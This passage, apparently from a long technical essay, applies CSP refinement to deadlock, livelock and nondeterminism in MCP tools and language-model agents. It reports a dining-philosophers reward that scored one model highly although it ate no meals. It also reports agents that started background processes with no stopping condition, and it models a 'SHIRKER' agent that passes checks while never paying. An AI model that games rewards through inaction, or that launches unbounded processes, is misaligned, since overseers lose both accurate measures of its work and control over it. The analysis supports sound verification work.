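The derivation is correct only if CLIENT's alphabet includes *elicit* and *answer*, the messages that the client ought to handle but doesn't. A modeller could easily leave them out because CLIENT never performs them. In CSP, a process has no influence on events outside its alphabet, so the server could then perform both events alone, and the checker would find no deadlock.

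To repair the client, one lets it accept either message while it waits:

`CLIENT2 = call → WAIT`

`WAIT = result → CLIENT2 □ elicit → answer → WAIT`

The choice in WAIT must be external. If the formula used ⊓, the client might wait only for *result*, and the deadlock would return.

From outside, such a deadlock looks like a slow program. The GitHub user mjunaidca reported a hang of this sort in MCP. During a tool call, a server asked the client for its roots, the folders the user has chosen to share. The client had announced that it could supply them. No error or timeout followed, and both programs kept running without making progress. This matches the failure after ⟨call⟩, although the symptom alone doesn't prove the cause.

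A deadlock can also involve three parts, each waiting for another. iraritchiemeek, another developer, built a tool that shows the user a widget, a small interactive panel in the chat, and waits for a selection. It worked in the developer's own chat program but deadlocked in Claude.ai. Claude.ai held back the widget's final input until the tool returned, the tool waited for the widget, and the widget waited for its input. The tool and the widget were the same in both programs, so testing those two parts alone could not have shown whether the system would deadlock.

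MCP's developers have worked on the problem in the protocol itself. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots*, part of its Python software documentation, explains that a request for roots now fails with an error if the client has not declared support for them. In the model, this gives the server another event to perform when *elicit* cannot succeed. The protocol is also moving away from such callbacks, following a proposal in Roth and McCaffrey's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026).

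### A sender waiting for a reader

Issue 1764 in the MCP Python SDK's bug tracker describes a deadlock inside a single program. Many developers use the SDK to build their clients and servers. A tool that returned one or two items responded in about 150 milliseconds, but with three or more items the request hung indefinitely. The developer who reported the issue traced the hang to the unbuffered streams that carry messages between parts of the server. The AnyIO library provides these streams, and its *Streams* documentation explains that the default buffer size is 0, which makes a sender block until another task is ready to receive.

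A stream without a buffer is a synchronous channel, which CSP models with a single shared event for sending and receiving. According to the bug report, the server schedules the reader to start and carries on without waiting for it. If the reply is ready very soon, the sender reaches the stream before the reader does and blocks forever. As a first model, let *item* be the handover, *start* the reader's start, and *free* the moment when the sender moves on to other work:

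`SENDER = item → free → SENDER`

`READER = start → item → READER`

Here only *item* is shared, and there is no deadlock. The sender waits, the reader starts, and the handover takes place. A late reader therefore isn't enough to explain the hang. Something about the blocked sender must also keep the reader from starting, as it would if the reader could start only after the sender had moved on:

`READER = free → start → item → READER`

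With *free* shared as well, the sender needs the reader for *item*, the reader needs the sender for *free*, and the pair refuses all three events from the start. The bug report doesn't mention any such dependency, so its diagnosis is probably incomplete. Adding a buffer with room for 10 or 100 messages did end the hangs in the reporter's system. This is consistent with the second model, where a buffer lets the sender drop off the item and become free. However, the buffer helps only while it has room. If the sender has to deliver eleven items before the reader can start, a buffer of ten still leads to deadlock.

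A reader may be unable to start because no processor is available to run it. CSP models usually assume that a process that is ready to act can do so. Pedersen and Chalmers (2025), in *Verifying Correctness of Shared Channels in a Cooperatively Scheduled Process-Oriented Language*, dropped this assumption for the experimental language ProcessJ, whose channels have no buffers. They translated its implementation into CSP, including the schedulers that run the processes, and checked the result with FDR. The specification and implementation refined each other only when there were at least as many schedulers as processes, or enough to run any ready process immediately. A model that leaves out scheduling can therefore pass a check that the running program would fail.

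Developers often treat such bugs as a matter of odds. For a related hang when an MCP client shuts down, the developer akshan-main proposed closing the streams first, which addresses the cause, and raising the buffer size from 0 to 1 to make blocking less likely. The larger buffer alone would not change the result of a refinement check if the deadlocked state were still reachable, because failures record what can happen, not how often. Refinement checks are therefore useful for bugs that testing rarely triggers. Pedersen and Chalmers recall that FDR immediately found the deadlock in a small program for an imaginary Mars rover, while a tester would have to wait over 90 days for an even chance of seeing it.

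### Language models as dining philosophers

The standard example of deadlock is Dijkstra's problem of the dining philosophers. Several philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Cocotec's *FDR4*, the home page of the refinement checker, shows a version with eight philosophers. Each philosopher picks up one fork and then the other, eats, and puts both down. The script correctly asserts that a single philosopher is free of deadlock. But if all eight have picked up their first fork, each is ready only to pick up a fork that a neighbour is holding, so nobody can continue.

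Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the problem to language models. All the philosophers in a run were copies of one model. At each step a philosopher could grab the left or the right fork, release what it held, or wait. It saw the state of its own two forks, and a run lasted at most 30 steps. In one condition all five acted at the same moment, and in the other they took turns. The experiment covered five models from 2025 and an agent that picked its actions at random, with 20 or 30 runs for each. These are the shares of runs that ended in deadlock:

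| Agent | All act at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.0% |

When all acted at once, acting at random did better than any of the models, although the gap to GPT-5.2 is within the range of chance. This is probably because five copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice. If all of them grab the left fork, each then waits for a fork that its neighbor holds, and they deadlock on the first step.

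Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. A single round of messages before each action barely helped, and 86.7% of runs still deadlocked. With three rounds, none of 20 runs deadlocked, and with five rounds, one did. In a single round, the agents all announce their plans at the same time and cannot react to one another, whereas more rounds let them settle who goes first. With three rounds, the agents' actions matched their announcements 76.2% of the time.

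Adding a paragraph to the prompt worked equally well. Under its rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers take the left. Some neighbours then reach first for the same fork and only one of them can get it, so the five can never end up holding one fork each. Agreed rules also helped in a different set of tasks. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced deadlock and livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% by model-checking the agents' coordination protocol beforehand.

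DPBench defines deadlock more broadly than CSP does. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, even though the philosophers could still release their forks, which in CSP would be a possible event and so rule out deadlock. It also counts runs that reach the time limit before everyone has eaten enough. This explains why Claude Opus 4.5, surprisingly, did no better when the philosophers took turns. About 36% of its actions in the deadlocked runs were *wait*, and the philosophers held single forks until time ran out.

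The zeros in the table don't rule out deadlock. When the philosophers take turns, all five can still pick up their left forks one after another, and the random agent has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so in the first round alone. Thirty runs could well miss a deadlock that a refinement checker would report immediately. But a checker can't show that one model gets stuck in nine runs out of ten and another in one out of four, which matters a lot to a designer choosing between them.

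### A full score without a meal

In June 2026 the same researchers published a further experiment with a different scoring rule. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, ran 630 episodes with tables of five, ten and fifteen. The philosophers acted by calling tools, one of which, *think*, did nothing. Each episode received the reward

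`r = 1.0 · no_deadlock + 0.5 · throughput − 0.3 · unfairness − 0.1 · idling`

The first term is 1 if the episode ended without a deadlock, defined here as every philosopher holding exactly one fork. Throughput is the number of meals per philosopher per round, unfairness is the variance of the meal counts, and idling is the share of actions that were *think*.

At the table of five, Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 without eating a single meal. It deadlocked in 16.7% of episodes, which left 0.833 from the first term, and a little idling accounts for the remaining difference. GPT-5.4 did produce meals but earned only 0.454, because it deadlocked in more than half of its episodes. In a smaller experiment, the software around DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could not recognise any of the model's output as tool calls, so nothing happened at the table and the reward was 1.0 every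 time. That result concerns the software and not the model's abilities, but it shows that the formula can reward inaction.

The researchers also trained the model Qwen3-14B on this reward. After the one training run they evaluated, throughput at the table of five had fallen from 0.020 to 0.008, and the deadlock rate had risen slightly, from 86.7% to 90.0%. This is weak evidence about how the reward affects the model's behavior, because it comes from one run with no alternative reward for comparison.

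Failures refinement deals with one of the two ways of earning this reward without eating. A table where no philosopher ever acts is STOP, which in CSP is the plainest deadlock there is, so DF rejects it. But DF accepts

`THINKER = think → THINKER`

because THINKER never refuses *think*. By the formula, a table of such philosophers would earn 0.9, more than any of the seven models in the main experiment achieved at the table of five. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, got 0.866.

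To require meals, a specification has to limit the idling. Leaving the forks aside, one that allows at most one *think* before each meal would be

`DINER = (eat → DINER) ⊓ (think → eat → DINER)`

THINKER violates the specification both by producing the trace ⟨think, think⟩ and by refusing *eat* after its first *think*. A philosopher who thinks once and then stops has only permitted traces, so only the check on refusals detects the violation.

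The payment specification has the same structure. Every path through SPEC from *request* reaches *done*, *failed* or *stopped* within four events, and SPEC never permits the agent to stop before then. If an agent refines SPEC in the failures model, and the approver and the payment service respond when needed, the user gets an answer within four visible events of the request, unless the agent takes internal steps forever between two events.

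## How do divergences expose livelock?

An agent can also leave a user without an answer by working forever between two events. Suppose the agent has to look up the payee's account number before it asks for approval, and the lookup never succeeds:

`SEARCH = lookup → SEARCH`

`SPINNER = (request → SEARCH) \ {lookup}`

SPINNER accepts a request and then repeats the hidden lookup forever. Its only traces are ⟨⟩ and ⟨request⟩, both of which SPEC permits. Before the request, it is stable and offers *request*, as SPEC requires. After the request, it can always take another internal step, so it never reaches a stable state and has no failures for the checker to compare. SPINNER therefore passes the failures check. An agent that stopped after the request would fail the check because it would refuse *ask*, even though the user would see no response from either agent.

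A divergence, or livelock, is an endless run of internal steps. Schneider describes it as components interacting endlessly among themselves and excluding the outside world.

### The failures-divergences model

CSP's third model records where a process can diverge. The set divergences(P) contains every trace after which P can take internal steps forever, together with all extensions of those traces. The model also enlarges the set of failures, on the principle that a diverging process in effect refuses everything:

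`failures⊥(P) = failures(P) ∪ {(s, X) | s ∈ divergences(P)}`

Refinement is inclusion of both sets:

`SPEC ⊑FD IMPL  means  failures⊥(IMPL) ⊆ failures⊥(SPEC)  and  divergences(IMPL) ⊆ divergences(SPEC)`

Refinement no longer requires a separate condition on traces, because the condition on failures already covers them. After any trace, a process either can diverge or must reach a stable state, and in both cases it has a failure with that trace.

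SPEC never takes more than one internal step in a row, so divergences(SPEC) is empty and any process that refines SPEC must also be free of divergence. SPINNER can diverge after ⟨request⟩, so the checker rejects it and reports that trace.

The mere possibility of divergence is enough for rejection. Pedersen and Chalmers give the example

`P = a → STOP`

`Q = (a → STOP) ⊓ DIV`

where DIV does nothing but diverge. Q may behave exactly like P, and it refines P in the failures model because DIV has no stable states. In the failures-divergences model it does not refine P.

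In a finite graph, an endless run of internal steps must visit some state twice, so the checker looks for a cycle made only of τ arrows. This search makes the check slower. If both processes are known to be free of divergence, the failures check is enough, and Pedersen and Chalmers relied on this in their verification. *CSP Refinement* describes the vast majority of practical systems as free of divergence, but that manual dates from 2012, and agents that retry until something works may diverge more often.

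### What the model forgets after a divergence

Once a trace s is a divergence, the model assumes that the process can do anything at all afterwards. *A Branching Time Model of CSP* (2017) calls this "flooding": the model adds every conceivable failure and divergence that begins with s, whether or not the process can really produce it. *On CSP and the Algebraic Theory of Effects* (2010) expresses the same idea as an equation:

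`Chaos □ P = Chaos`

Here Chaos stands for a diverging process. Offering P as an alternative doesn't help, because the system may keep performing internal actions forever and never respond. Nobody can rely on a process that may already be diverging, and working out what else it might do makes the mathematics much harder for little practical benefit.

The model loses detail about agents that may spin forever. Suppose two agents may each spin forever after a request. When they don't spin, the first behaves like AGENT and the second pays without approval. The model treats them as the same process. Both fail against SPEC, but an engineer can't tell from the result which of them is dangerous.

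A divergence in the specification does more harm. *CSP Refinement* presents it as a deliberate way to describe "don't care" situations, but an author can also introduce one by accident. Suppose the author writes the account lookup into the specification, lets it repeat without limit, and hides it. The specification can then diverge after ⟨request⟩, so it permits everything from that point on, and HASTY refines it despite paying without approval. The trace check ignores divergence, so it would still reject HASTY. It is therefore worth checking a specification for divergence before checking anything against it.

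### The same loop, visible and hidden

Whether a loop counts as livelock depends on what the modeller hides. *A Static Analysis Framework for Livelock Freedom in CSP* (2013) includes the rule that hiding a set of events A creates a divergence wherever the process can perform an infinite sequence that, from some point on, contains only events from A.

MCP has a loop of exactly this kind. Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *Tasks Extension*, describe how a server can answer a slow tool call with a task handle, a reference number for work in progress. The client then polls, which means that it repeatedly asks for the task's status until the task has completed, failed or been cancelled. Leaving out failure and cancellation, the client is

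`CLIENT = call → POLL`

`POLL = get → (working → POLL □ completed → result → CLIENT)`

where *get* is a poll and *result* hands the answer to whatever program made the call. If the server always replies *working*, the client produces the trace ⟨call, get, working, get, working⟩ and so on without end. Every step is a visible event, so there is no divergence, and a specification that allows polling would accept it. After hiding *get*, *working* and *completed*, the same client talking to the same server diverges after ⟨call⟩.

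Real software hides these events. Chang and McCaffrey advise developers that existing client code can poll internally and return only the final result, and the Model Context Protocol's C# library has a function that does this. An engineer watching the network traffic sees a healthy exchange of messages, but the calling program receives nothing until polling ends. A check meant to protect users should therefore hide any events that users can't see.

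The polling replaced an older request that blocked until the whole task was complete. The Model Context Protocol removed that request in its July 2026 revision. A client that might once have hung on a single message can now keep polling forever instead.

### Does MCP limit its loops?

The tasks extension sets no limit on the number of polls. Clients are to keep polling until the task reaches a final status or they send a cancellation. A server can suggest an interval between polls, which limits how often the client polls but not how many times. Each task also has a lifetime, but the server may set it to "unlimited" or change it later. If the lifetime is finite, the client may stop polling once it expires, but does not have to.

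The client can end its loop by requesting cancellation, because it can then stop polling at once. The server only has to acknowledge the request and need not stop the work, so the payment, or whatever the task was, may still go through.

For single requests, the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends a maximum timeout that applies even if progress messages keep arriving. This doesn't prevent endless polling, because each poll is a separate request and the timeout never expires if the server promptly answers "working" every time.

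The second loop comes from Roth and McCaffrey's replacement for callbacks. When a server needs more information, it now ends the call with the result "input required" instead of asking the client mid-call, and the client makes the call again with the answers attached. Under the final text, the server may respond this way on repeated attempts and should ask again if a necessary answer is missing, with no maximum number of rounds stated.

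If each round asks the user a question, the user can at least see the loop. But the server may also return "input required" without asking for anything, and the client may then retry immediately. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a sensible use for this, in which an overloaded server sends the saved state of the work to the client, which returns it later. If a server does this every time, it creates a loop that no user can see.

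The protocol doesn't limit the number of rounds, but the libraries do. MCP's Python library, which runs Roth and McCaffrey's loop hidden from the caller, stops with an error after 10 rounds by default. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* gives a limit of 8 for the Ruby library when it serves older clients. The Python documentation shows how easily a call can reach the limit. The library ties each answer to the exact wording of its question, so that a server can't apply an old answer to a new question. If a developer includes the current time in the question, the wording changes every round, each answer looks out of date, and the server sends the question again until the limit ends the call.

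### Bounds, timeouts and permission to give up

A limit on attempts removes the divergence. If the payment agent tries the lookup at most ten times and then reports *failed*, its graph no longer has a cycle of internal steps. This form of CSP does not model how long steps take, so a limit of ten billion would also pass the divergence check, even though it could leave the user waiting far too long.

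The agent with the limit still doesn't refine SPEC, because it has the trace ⟨request, failed⟩ and SPEC permits only *ask* after a request. *Modeling Agent Coordination with CSP*, a programming tutorial from agenticraft, describes the same problem. It adds a timeout to an agent, which then falls back to a cached value. The tutorial warns that this safer version may not refine the original agent, because the original never uses a cached value.

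The specification has to permit giving up:

`SPEC2 = request → ((ask → …) ⊓ (failed → SPEC2))`

The dots stand for the rest of SPEC, returning to SPEC2 at the end. The agent with ten attempts can now pass, but so can

`LAZY = request → failed → LAZY`

which reports failure on every request without looking anything up. One could demand a *timeout* event from an outside clock before *failed*, but then a lazy agent could simply wait for the clock. If users want a real attempt, the specification must make some part of the attempt visible, for instance by requiring at least one *lookup* before *failed*.

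A limit also has to apply to the loop that could otherwise run forever. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat model calls or tool calls without an effective limit. Their tool builds a graph of the code and the calls that agent frameworks make implicitly, looks for cycles, and checks whether a limit applies to each one. For example, an inner agent may be capped at 20 turns while an outer loop with no cap restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects the result.

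The tool reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. One was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returned an empty reply, the program added the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again, with no limit on retries. The model usually replies, which ends such a loop, but Hou and colleagues counted it because only the model's output could end it. Q likewise counts as divergent even though it may behave well.

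Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop. That figure describes code, not how often agents get stuck when they run. It is probably too low, because the review found seven loops that the tool had missed, and the tool does not check for agents that make no progress for reasons invisible in the code.

### Fairness and "eventually"

An engineer might object that the divergence check is too strict. Suppose each lookup can either succeed or fail:

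`FIND = lookup → (found → ask → … ⊓ missing → FIND)`

With *lookup*, *found* and *missing* hidden, this agent diverges because the model includes the run in which every lookup fails. If each lookup independently fails 1% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 10^20, and the chance of failing forever is zero. CSP's standard models have no probabilities, so they treat the endless run like any other.

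Other formalisms can exclude such runs by assuming fairness. TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is based on temporal logic, which has an operator for "eventually". The requirement that every request gets an answer looks like this:

`requested ~> answered`

To prove that every open request is eventually followed by an answer, an engineer states which steps can't be put off forever. Weak fairness means that a step must eventually happen if it stays possible from some point on. Strong fairness means that it must eventually happen if it becomes possible again and again, even with interruptions. FIND needs strong fairness for *found* because *found* is possible only just after a lookup and stops being possible while the next lookup is under way.

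The failures-divergences model can't express such an assumption. Some important liveness properties can't be written as a refinement check in any of the standard CSP models that FDR can handle, and Schneider adds infinite traces to the model to handle liveness. But when the CSP check succeeds, it proves something stronger than "eventually", which sets no deadline, so that even an answer after a thousand years would satisfy it. A process with 500 states and no divergence can take at most 499 internal steps in a row.

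Sometimes "eventually" is the wrong thing to ask for. Consider an agent that drafts a contract for a reviewer:

`DRAFTER = draft → (accept → sign → DRAFTER □ reject → DRAFTER)`

The reviewer may be right to reject every draft, perhaps because the deal is bad. A requirement that some draft is eventually accepted would then fail even though the agent did nothing wrong. Assuming strong fairness for *accept* would make the requirement provable, but only by assuming that the reviewer eventually accepts a draft, and a reviewer should be free to keep rejecting them. It is more reasonable to require that the agent responds to each verdict and that somebody can stop the process. TraceFix, a method that model-checks coordination protocols for agents, does not check liveness.

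In CSP, the endless rejections do not count as a divergence as long as they are visible. If the reviewer is a second language model inside the same product, and the product hides the exchange, the user waits without seeing any output and the checker reports a divergence. Both results seem right.

### How often do language-model agents loop?

Researchers usually count repeated actions, which are easier to observe than livelock. The best-known classification of agent failures is MAST (Cemri et al., 2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST draws on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and distinguishes 14 types of failure, including repeating steps already taken and not recognising when a task is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies these categories to agents that investigate faults, and puts repeated steps at 15.7% and failure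 to recognise completion at 12.4%.

Other counts vary widely with the model, the task and the definition:

- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted runs in which an agent made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row. This happened in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's.
- *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that 21% of one web agent's actions were repeats, and 19% of another's.
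- *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) had models navigate from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro went in circles in 13% of the easy tasks. On tasks of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both did so in 73%.

Many of these loops end by themselves. Gemini 3 Pro recovered from 62% of its loops on the easy tasks, whereas Kimi K2 recovered from 29% on the medium ones and Llama from 17%. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in a larger share of its successful runs (71%) than of its failed ones (59%), probably because an investigation often involves looking at the same thing twice.

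On other tasks, repetition is a bad sign. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested an agent on household tasks, map reading and cooking, all in text. These are the runs with repeated steps:

| Task | Runs | Runs with repeated steps | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 134 | 44 | 30 |
| Map reading | 100 | 64 | 61 |
| Cooking | 100 | 51 | 44 |

Map-reading runs that contained repetition almost always failed, but nearly a third of the household runs with repetition succeeded. *Stop Going in Circles* therefore treats repetition as a sign that the agent needs help, not as proof of failure.

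Training can greatly reduce looping. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation. On the CodeGym benchmark, the small model Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 57.3%. Penalising repeats during reinforcement learning cut it to 15.0%, and DeLoop's own training method, which uses the repeats as its only labels, cut it to 6.1%.

Benchmarks normally stop an agent after a set number of steps, but deployed agents may have no such limit. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observed agents with access to email, chat and files, and found that they fell into endless conversations that used up resources. They also readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

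### Livelock and slow work

No finite test can distinguish SPINNER from an agent that would find the account on its next lookup, and the same is true of any silent agent. Inspecting the agent's internal state helps if the agent is a deterministic program with a finite number of states and no outside input, because returning to an earlier state then proves that it will loop forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. A language-model agent usually adds each attempt to its context, so its state keeps changing even while its actions stay the same, and random sampling may break the pattern at any step. The divergence check avoids these difficulties by working on a finite model of the agent.

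In practice, developers set a limit and accept some mistakes. When an MCP server returns "input required" without a question, the Python client waits 50 milliseconds before retrying and gradually increases the pause to 250. Ten rounds include only about two seconds of waiting, so a valid call could fail if the server stays overloaded for much longer. Rules based on repetition have the same weakness. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* halt when they repeat an action more than three times on the same observation. Under that rule, a client that polled a bank transfer five times and got "working" each time would have to stop, even if the transfer was about to go through.

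## What may a system do with the choices a specification leaves open?

SPEC lets the agent report a failure after an approval because payment services sometimes break, but SPEC's internal choice doesn't depend on whether the service is working. Lowe (2004), in *Semantic models for information flow*, calls such a choice under-specification, which the builder may settle in any way. The agent is therefore allowed to always choose the option the user likes least.

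### The agent that never pays

`SHIRKER = request → ask → (approve → failed → SHIRKER □ deny → stopped → SHIRKER)`

SHIRKER accepts requests, asks for approval and obeys a denial. If the approver agrees, it reports a failure without contacting the payment service.

It refines SPEC in all three models. The search over pairs of states visits five pairs and finds no forbidden event. After an approval SHIRKER refuses *pay*, but SPEC may refuse it too, as long as *failed* remains possible. SHIRKER takes no internal steps, so it cannot diverge. One can also see the result without a search. Q always refines P ⊓ Q, and CSP's operators preserve refinement, so a builder may replace

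`(pay → done → SPEC) ⊓ (failed → SPEC)`

with either half. Keeping the left half gives AGENT, and keeping the right half gives SHIRKER.

Reeves and Streader (2010), in *Contexts, refinement and determinism*, describe refinement at a single level of abstraction as reducing nondeterminism until the behaviour is deterministic. AGENT and SHIRKER are both possible end points, and neither refines the other, so the relation gives no reason to prefer AGENT, which pays. In Hoare's ordering, where more predictable processes are better, SHIRKER ranks above SPEC because its user can be sure that an approved payment won't go through, whereas SPEC leaves the outcome uncertain.

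Part of the trouble is that ⊓ has several uses. Schneider lists three: in a specification it expresses a disjunction of possibilities, in a design it indicates that several approaches would do, and in an implementation it describes real unpredictability at run time. In SPEC, ⊓ was meant to express unpredictability, since the service may or may not be up, but the formula lets the builder choose freely.

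Reading the operator this generously ensures that a guarantee covers every implementation, however it chooses and for whatever reason. Computer scientists often check for this by imagining that a demon makes the open choices and always picks the worst alternative, since whatever holds despite the demon holds for every implementation. "No payment without approval" holds even then, but "approved payments go through" can fail, and SPEC never guaranteed it.

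### Two ways to repair the specification

One repair is to permit *failed* only after a visible error from the payment service:

`SPEC3 = request → ask → (approve → send → (paid → done → SPEC3 □ error → failed → SPEC3) □ deny → stopped → SPEC3)`

Here *send* is the call to the service, and *paid* and *error* are the service's two possible replies. The choice between them is external because the service makes it. SHIRKER does not refine SPEC3 because SHIRKER has the trace ⟨request, ask, approve, failed⟩, which SPEC3 does not allow. An agent that refines SPEC3 must be ready to send every approved payment and can report a failure only if an error has occurred.

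The repair replaces one event with three and relies on assumptions about the service. CSP does not record who starts an event, so the formula can't require that *error* comes from the service. The engineer must ensure that the agent cannot produce it, for instance by recording replies at the service's end. An agent could also cause a genuine error by sending a wrong account number. To prevent that, the specification would also have to fix the contents of *send*. If the service never replies, the agent waits forever, so a practical version needs a timeout, which adds another way to reach *failed*.

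The internal choice has not disappeared. It has moved into the description of the service:

`SERVICE = send → ((paid → SERVICE) ⊓ (error → SERVICE))`

That is a better place for it, because the service's unreliability was the reason for having the choice at all.

The other repair is to require a success rate, such as 99% of approved payments going through. None of CSP's three models can express such a rate across all runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses similar promises in service agreements. One can check each run separately for a mean response time below one second, but a mean over all runs has to be checked on the runs together, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

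A specification can instead limit failures within a run, for example to at most one in any 100 consecutive approvals. It then needs about 600 states, compared with eight in SPEC, because it must track the 99 successful payments required after each failure. This limit also forbids a second failure while the service is still down, which brings back the problem that *failed* was meant to solve. The agent still decides which payment fails, so it can use a single permitted failure to block a particular payment.

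### A secret that leaks through a permitted choice

With secrets, an open choice can do harm even when the user would be happy with either alternative. Suppose a system receives a secret bit and then goes left or right, and an outsider can see only *left* and *right*:

`SAFE = secret.0 → ((left → SAFE) ⊓ (right → SAFE)) □ secret.1 → ((left → SAFE) ⊓ (right → SAFE))`

Either direction may follow either bit, so going by this description, an outsider who sees *left* learns nothing about which bit it was. Now a builder settles the two choices:

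`LEAK = secret.0 → left → LEAK □ secret.1 → right → LEAK`

LEAK refines SAFE in all three models because it only resolves choices that SAFE leaves open, but the outsider can now read every bit.

This is the refinement paradox, which Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* traces to Jacob's *Security specifications* (1988). McIver and Morgan argue that it isn't a paradox, because refinement preserves only some properties, and ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed either.

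A designer can also cause a leak of this kind by accident. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) gives an example with three events that can happen in any order, each at most once. An outsider sees *a* and *b*, but *h* is secret. A designer decides that *b* should happen only after *a* or *h*. This removes some traces and adds none, so the result is a refinement. But an outsider who sees *b* before *a* now knows that *h* has happened.

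Refinement preserves safety properties, as Mantel explains, because they only forbid traces and refinement adds none. Secrecy, however, depends on the presence of certain traces, which refinement can remove. In SAFE, the trace ⟨secret.0, left⟩ reveals nothing about the secret only because ⟨secret.1, left⟩ is also possible.

### Roscoe's condition

Lowe describes a strict remedy proposed by Bill Roscoe, who helped develop the theory of CSP. It counts a system as secure only if the outsider's view of it is deterministic. A process is nondeterministic if, after some trace, it may either perform or refuse the same event. To check this, one deletes the secret events from the traces, allows for the possibility that they never happen, and tests whether what remains is deterministic. If it is, no refinement can introduce a leak, because the outsider's view contains no open choice that a builder could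 tie to the secret.

SAFE and LEAK both fail this test. Even a process that went left after either bit would fail, because an outsider who saw *left* would learn that somebody had entered a bit. To pass, the process would have to allow *left* whether or not anyone had entered a bit.

The condition also rejects harmless systems. One of Lowe's examples is, with the events renamed,

`(left → STOP) ⊓ (right → STOP)`

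This process has no secret events to leak, but its visible choice is nondeterministic. Lowe also considers the same choice running alongside an unrelated secret event. This system is safe if the engineers build it from two separate parts. However, CSP's usual models contain only the resulting behaviour, not how the system makes its choices. In the failures-divergences model, a process that may turn into a blatant leak or into CHAOS is identical to CHAOS alone, which counts as secure under one of the older definitions of secrecy. Lowe therefore built a more detailed model that tracks how choices are resolved.

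### Refinement that preserves ignorance

Morgan changes the refinement relation and keeps the specifications as they are. The method applies to sequential programs with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. Morgan adds a third variable, H, called the shadow of h, which holds the set of values h could have, given what an observer has seen so far. The observer knows the program's text and remembers all earlier values of v, so setting v to h and then overwriting v with 0 still reveals h.

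Under the new relation, every outcome of the implementation must match an outcome of the specification that has the same v and h and a shadow that is no larger. The observer of the implementation is then at least as ignorant as the specification promised. Suppose that h is 0 and that the observer initially considers both 0 and 1 possible:

| Program | Possible outcomes (v, h, H) | Refines the choice in the top row? |
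|---|---|---|
| Choose v from {0, 1} | (0, 0, {0, 1}) and (1, 0, {0, 1}) | Yes, trivially |
| Set v to 0 | (0, 0, {0, 1}) | Yes |
| Set v to h | (0, 0, {0}) | No |

Setting v to 0 and setting v to h give the same visible result here, but copying h shrinks the shadow to a single value. The builder may therefore make the choice in any way that doesn't depend on the secret. Roscoe's condition would remove this freedom.

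Morgan tested the relation on the dining cryptographers, a well-known puzzle about anonymity. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has already paid for their dinner. They want to know which, without revealing the payer if it was one of them. Each pair flips a coin that the third person cannot see. Each cryptographer then counts the 1s among three bits, the two coins he can see and a bit that is 1 if he paid and 0 if he didn't, and announces whether the count is odd. Each coin is counted in two announcements, so it cancels out when the three announcements are combined, and the result shows whether one of the cryptographers paid but not which one.

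Morgan derived this protocol in small steps from a one-line specification. In a variant, each cryptographer adds one coin to his own bit and subtracts the other. The coins still cancel and the final answer is correct, so the variant is a valid refinement in the ordinary sense. But a cryptographer who paid and whose coins show 1 and 0 announces 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Only someone who paid can announce 2, so the announcement reveals that he paid, and the variant is not a valid refinement under Morgan's relation.

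The original method has just one observer and leaves out loops, concurrency and probability. In *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, Kammüller (2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to generalise Morgan's solution to systems with several actors and policies. Mantel instead devised operators that adjust a designer's planned restriction so that it preserves secrecy, by forbidding either more or less than the designer intended. In the example with three events, forbidding *b* before *a*, whether or not *h* has happened, would preserve secrecy.

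### Which requirements survive refinement?

Clarkson and Schneider found the exact boundary. (This is again Fred Schneider, of *Defining Liveness*.) A property in that paper's sense, which they call a trace property, is a set of traces. A hyperproperty **H** is a set of such sets, and a system with the set of traces T has it if

`T ∈ H`

A hyperproperty can thus depend on the whole set of traces, whereas a trace property holds or fails for each trace separately. Refinement replaces T with a subset of T, so it preserves exactly those hyperproperties **H** that are subset-closed, meaning that whenever **H** contains a set of traces, it also contains every subset of that set.

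Refinement preserves one definition of secrecy, observational determinism, but not another, generalised noninterference. Observational determinism requires that any two runs that look the same to the outsider at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs can't create a pair that violates this. Generalised noninterference requires that, for any two runs, the system also has a run that combines the secret inputs of one with the visible events of the other. SAFE satisfies this, but LEAK does not, because it has the traces ⟨secret.0, left⟩ and ⟨secret.1, right⟩ but lacks ⟨secret.0, right⟩.

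| Requirement | Does trace refinement preserve it? |
|---|---|
| The agent never pays without approval | Yes |
| Runs that look alike at the start stay alike (observational determinism) | Yes |
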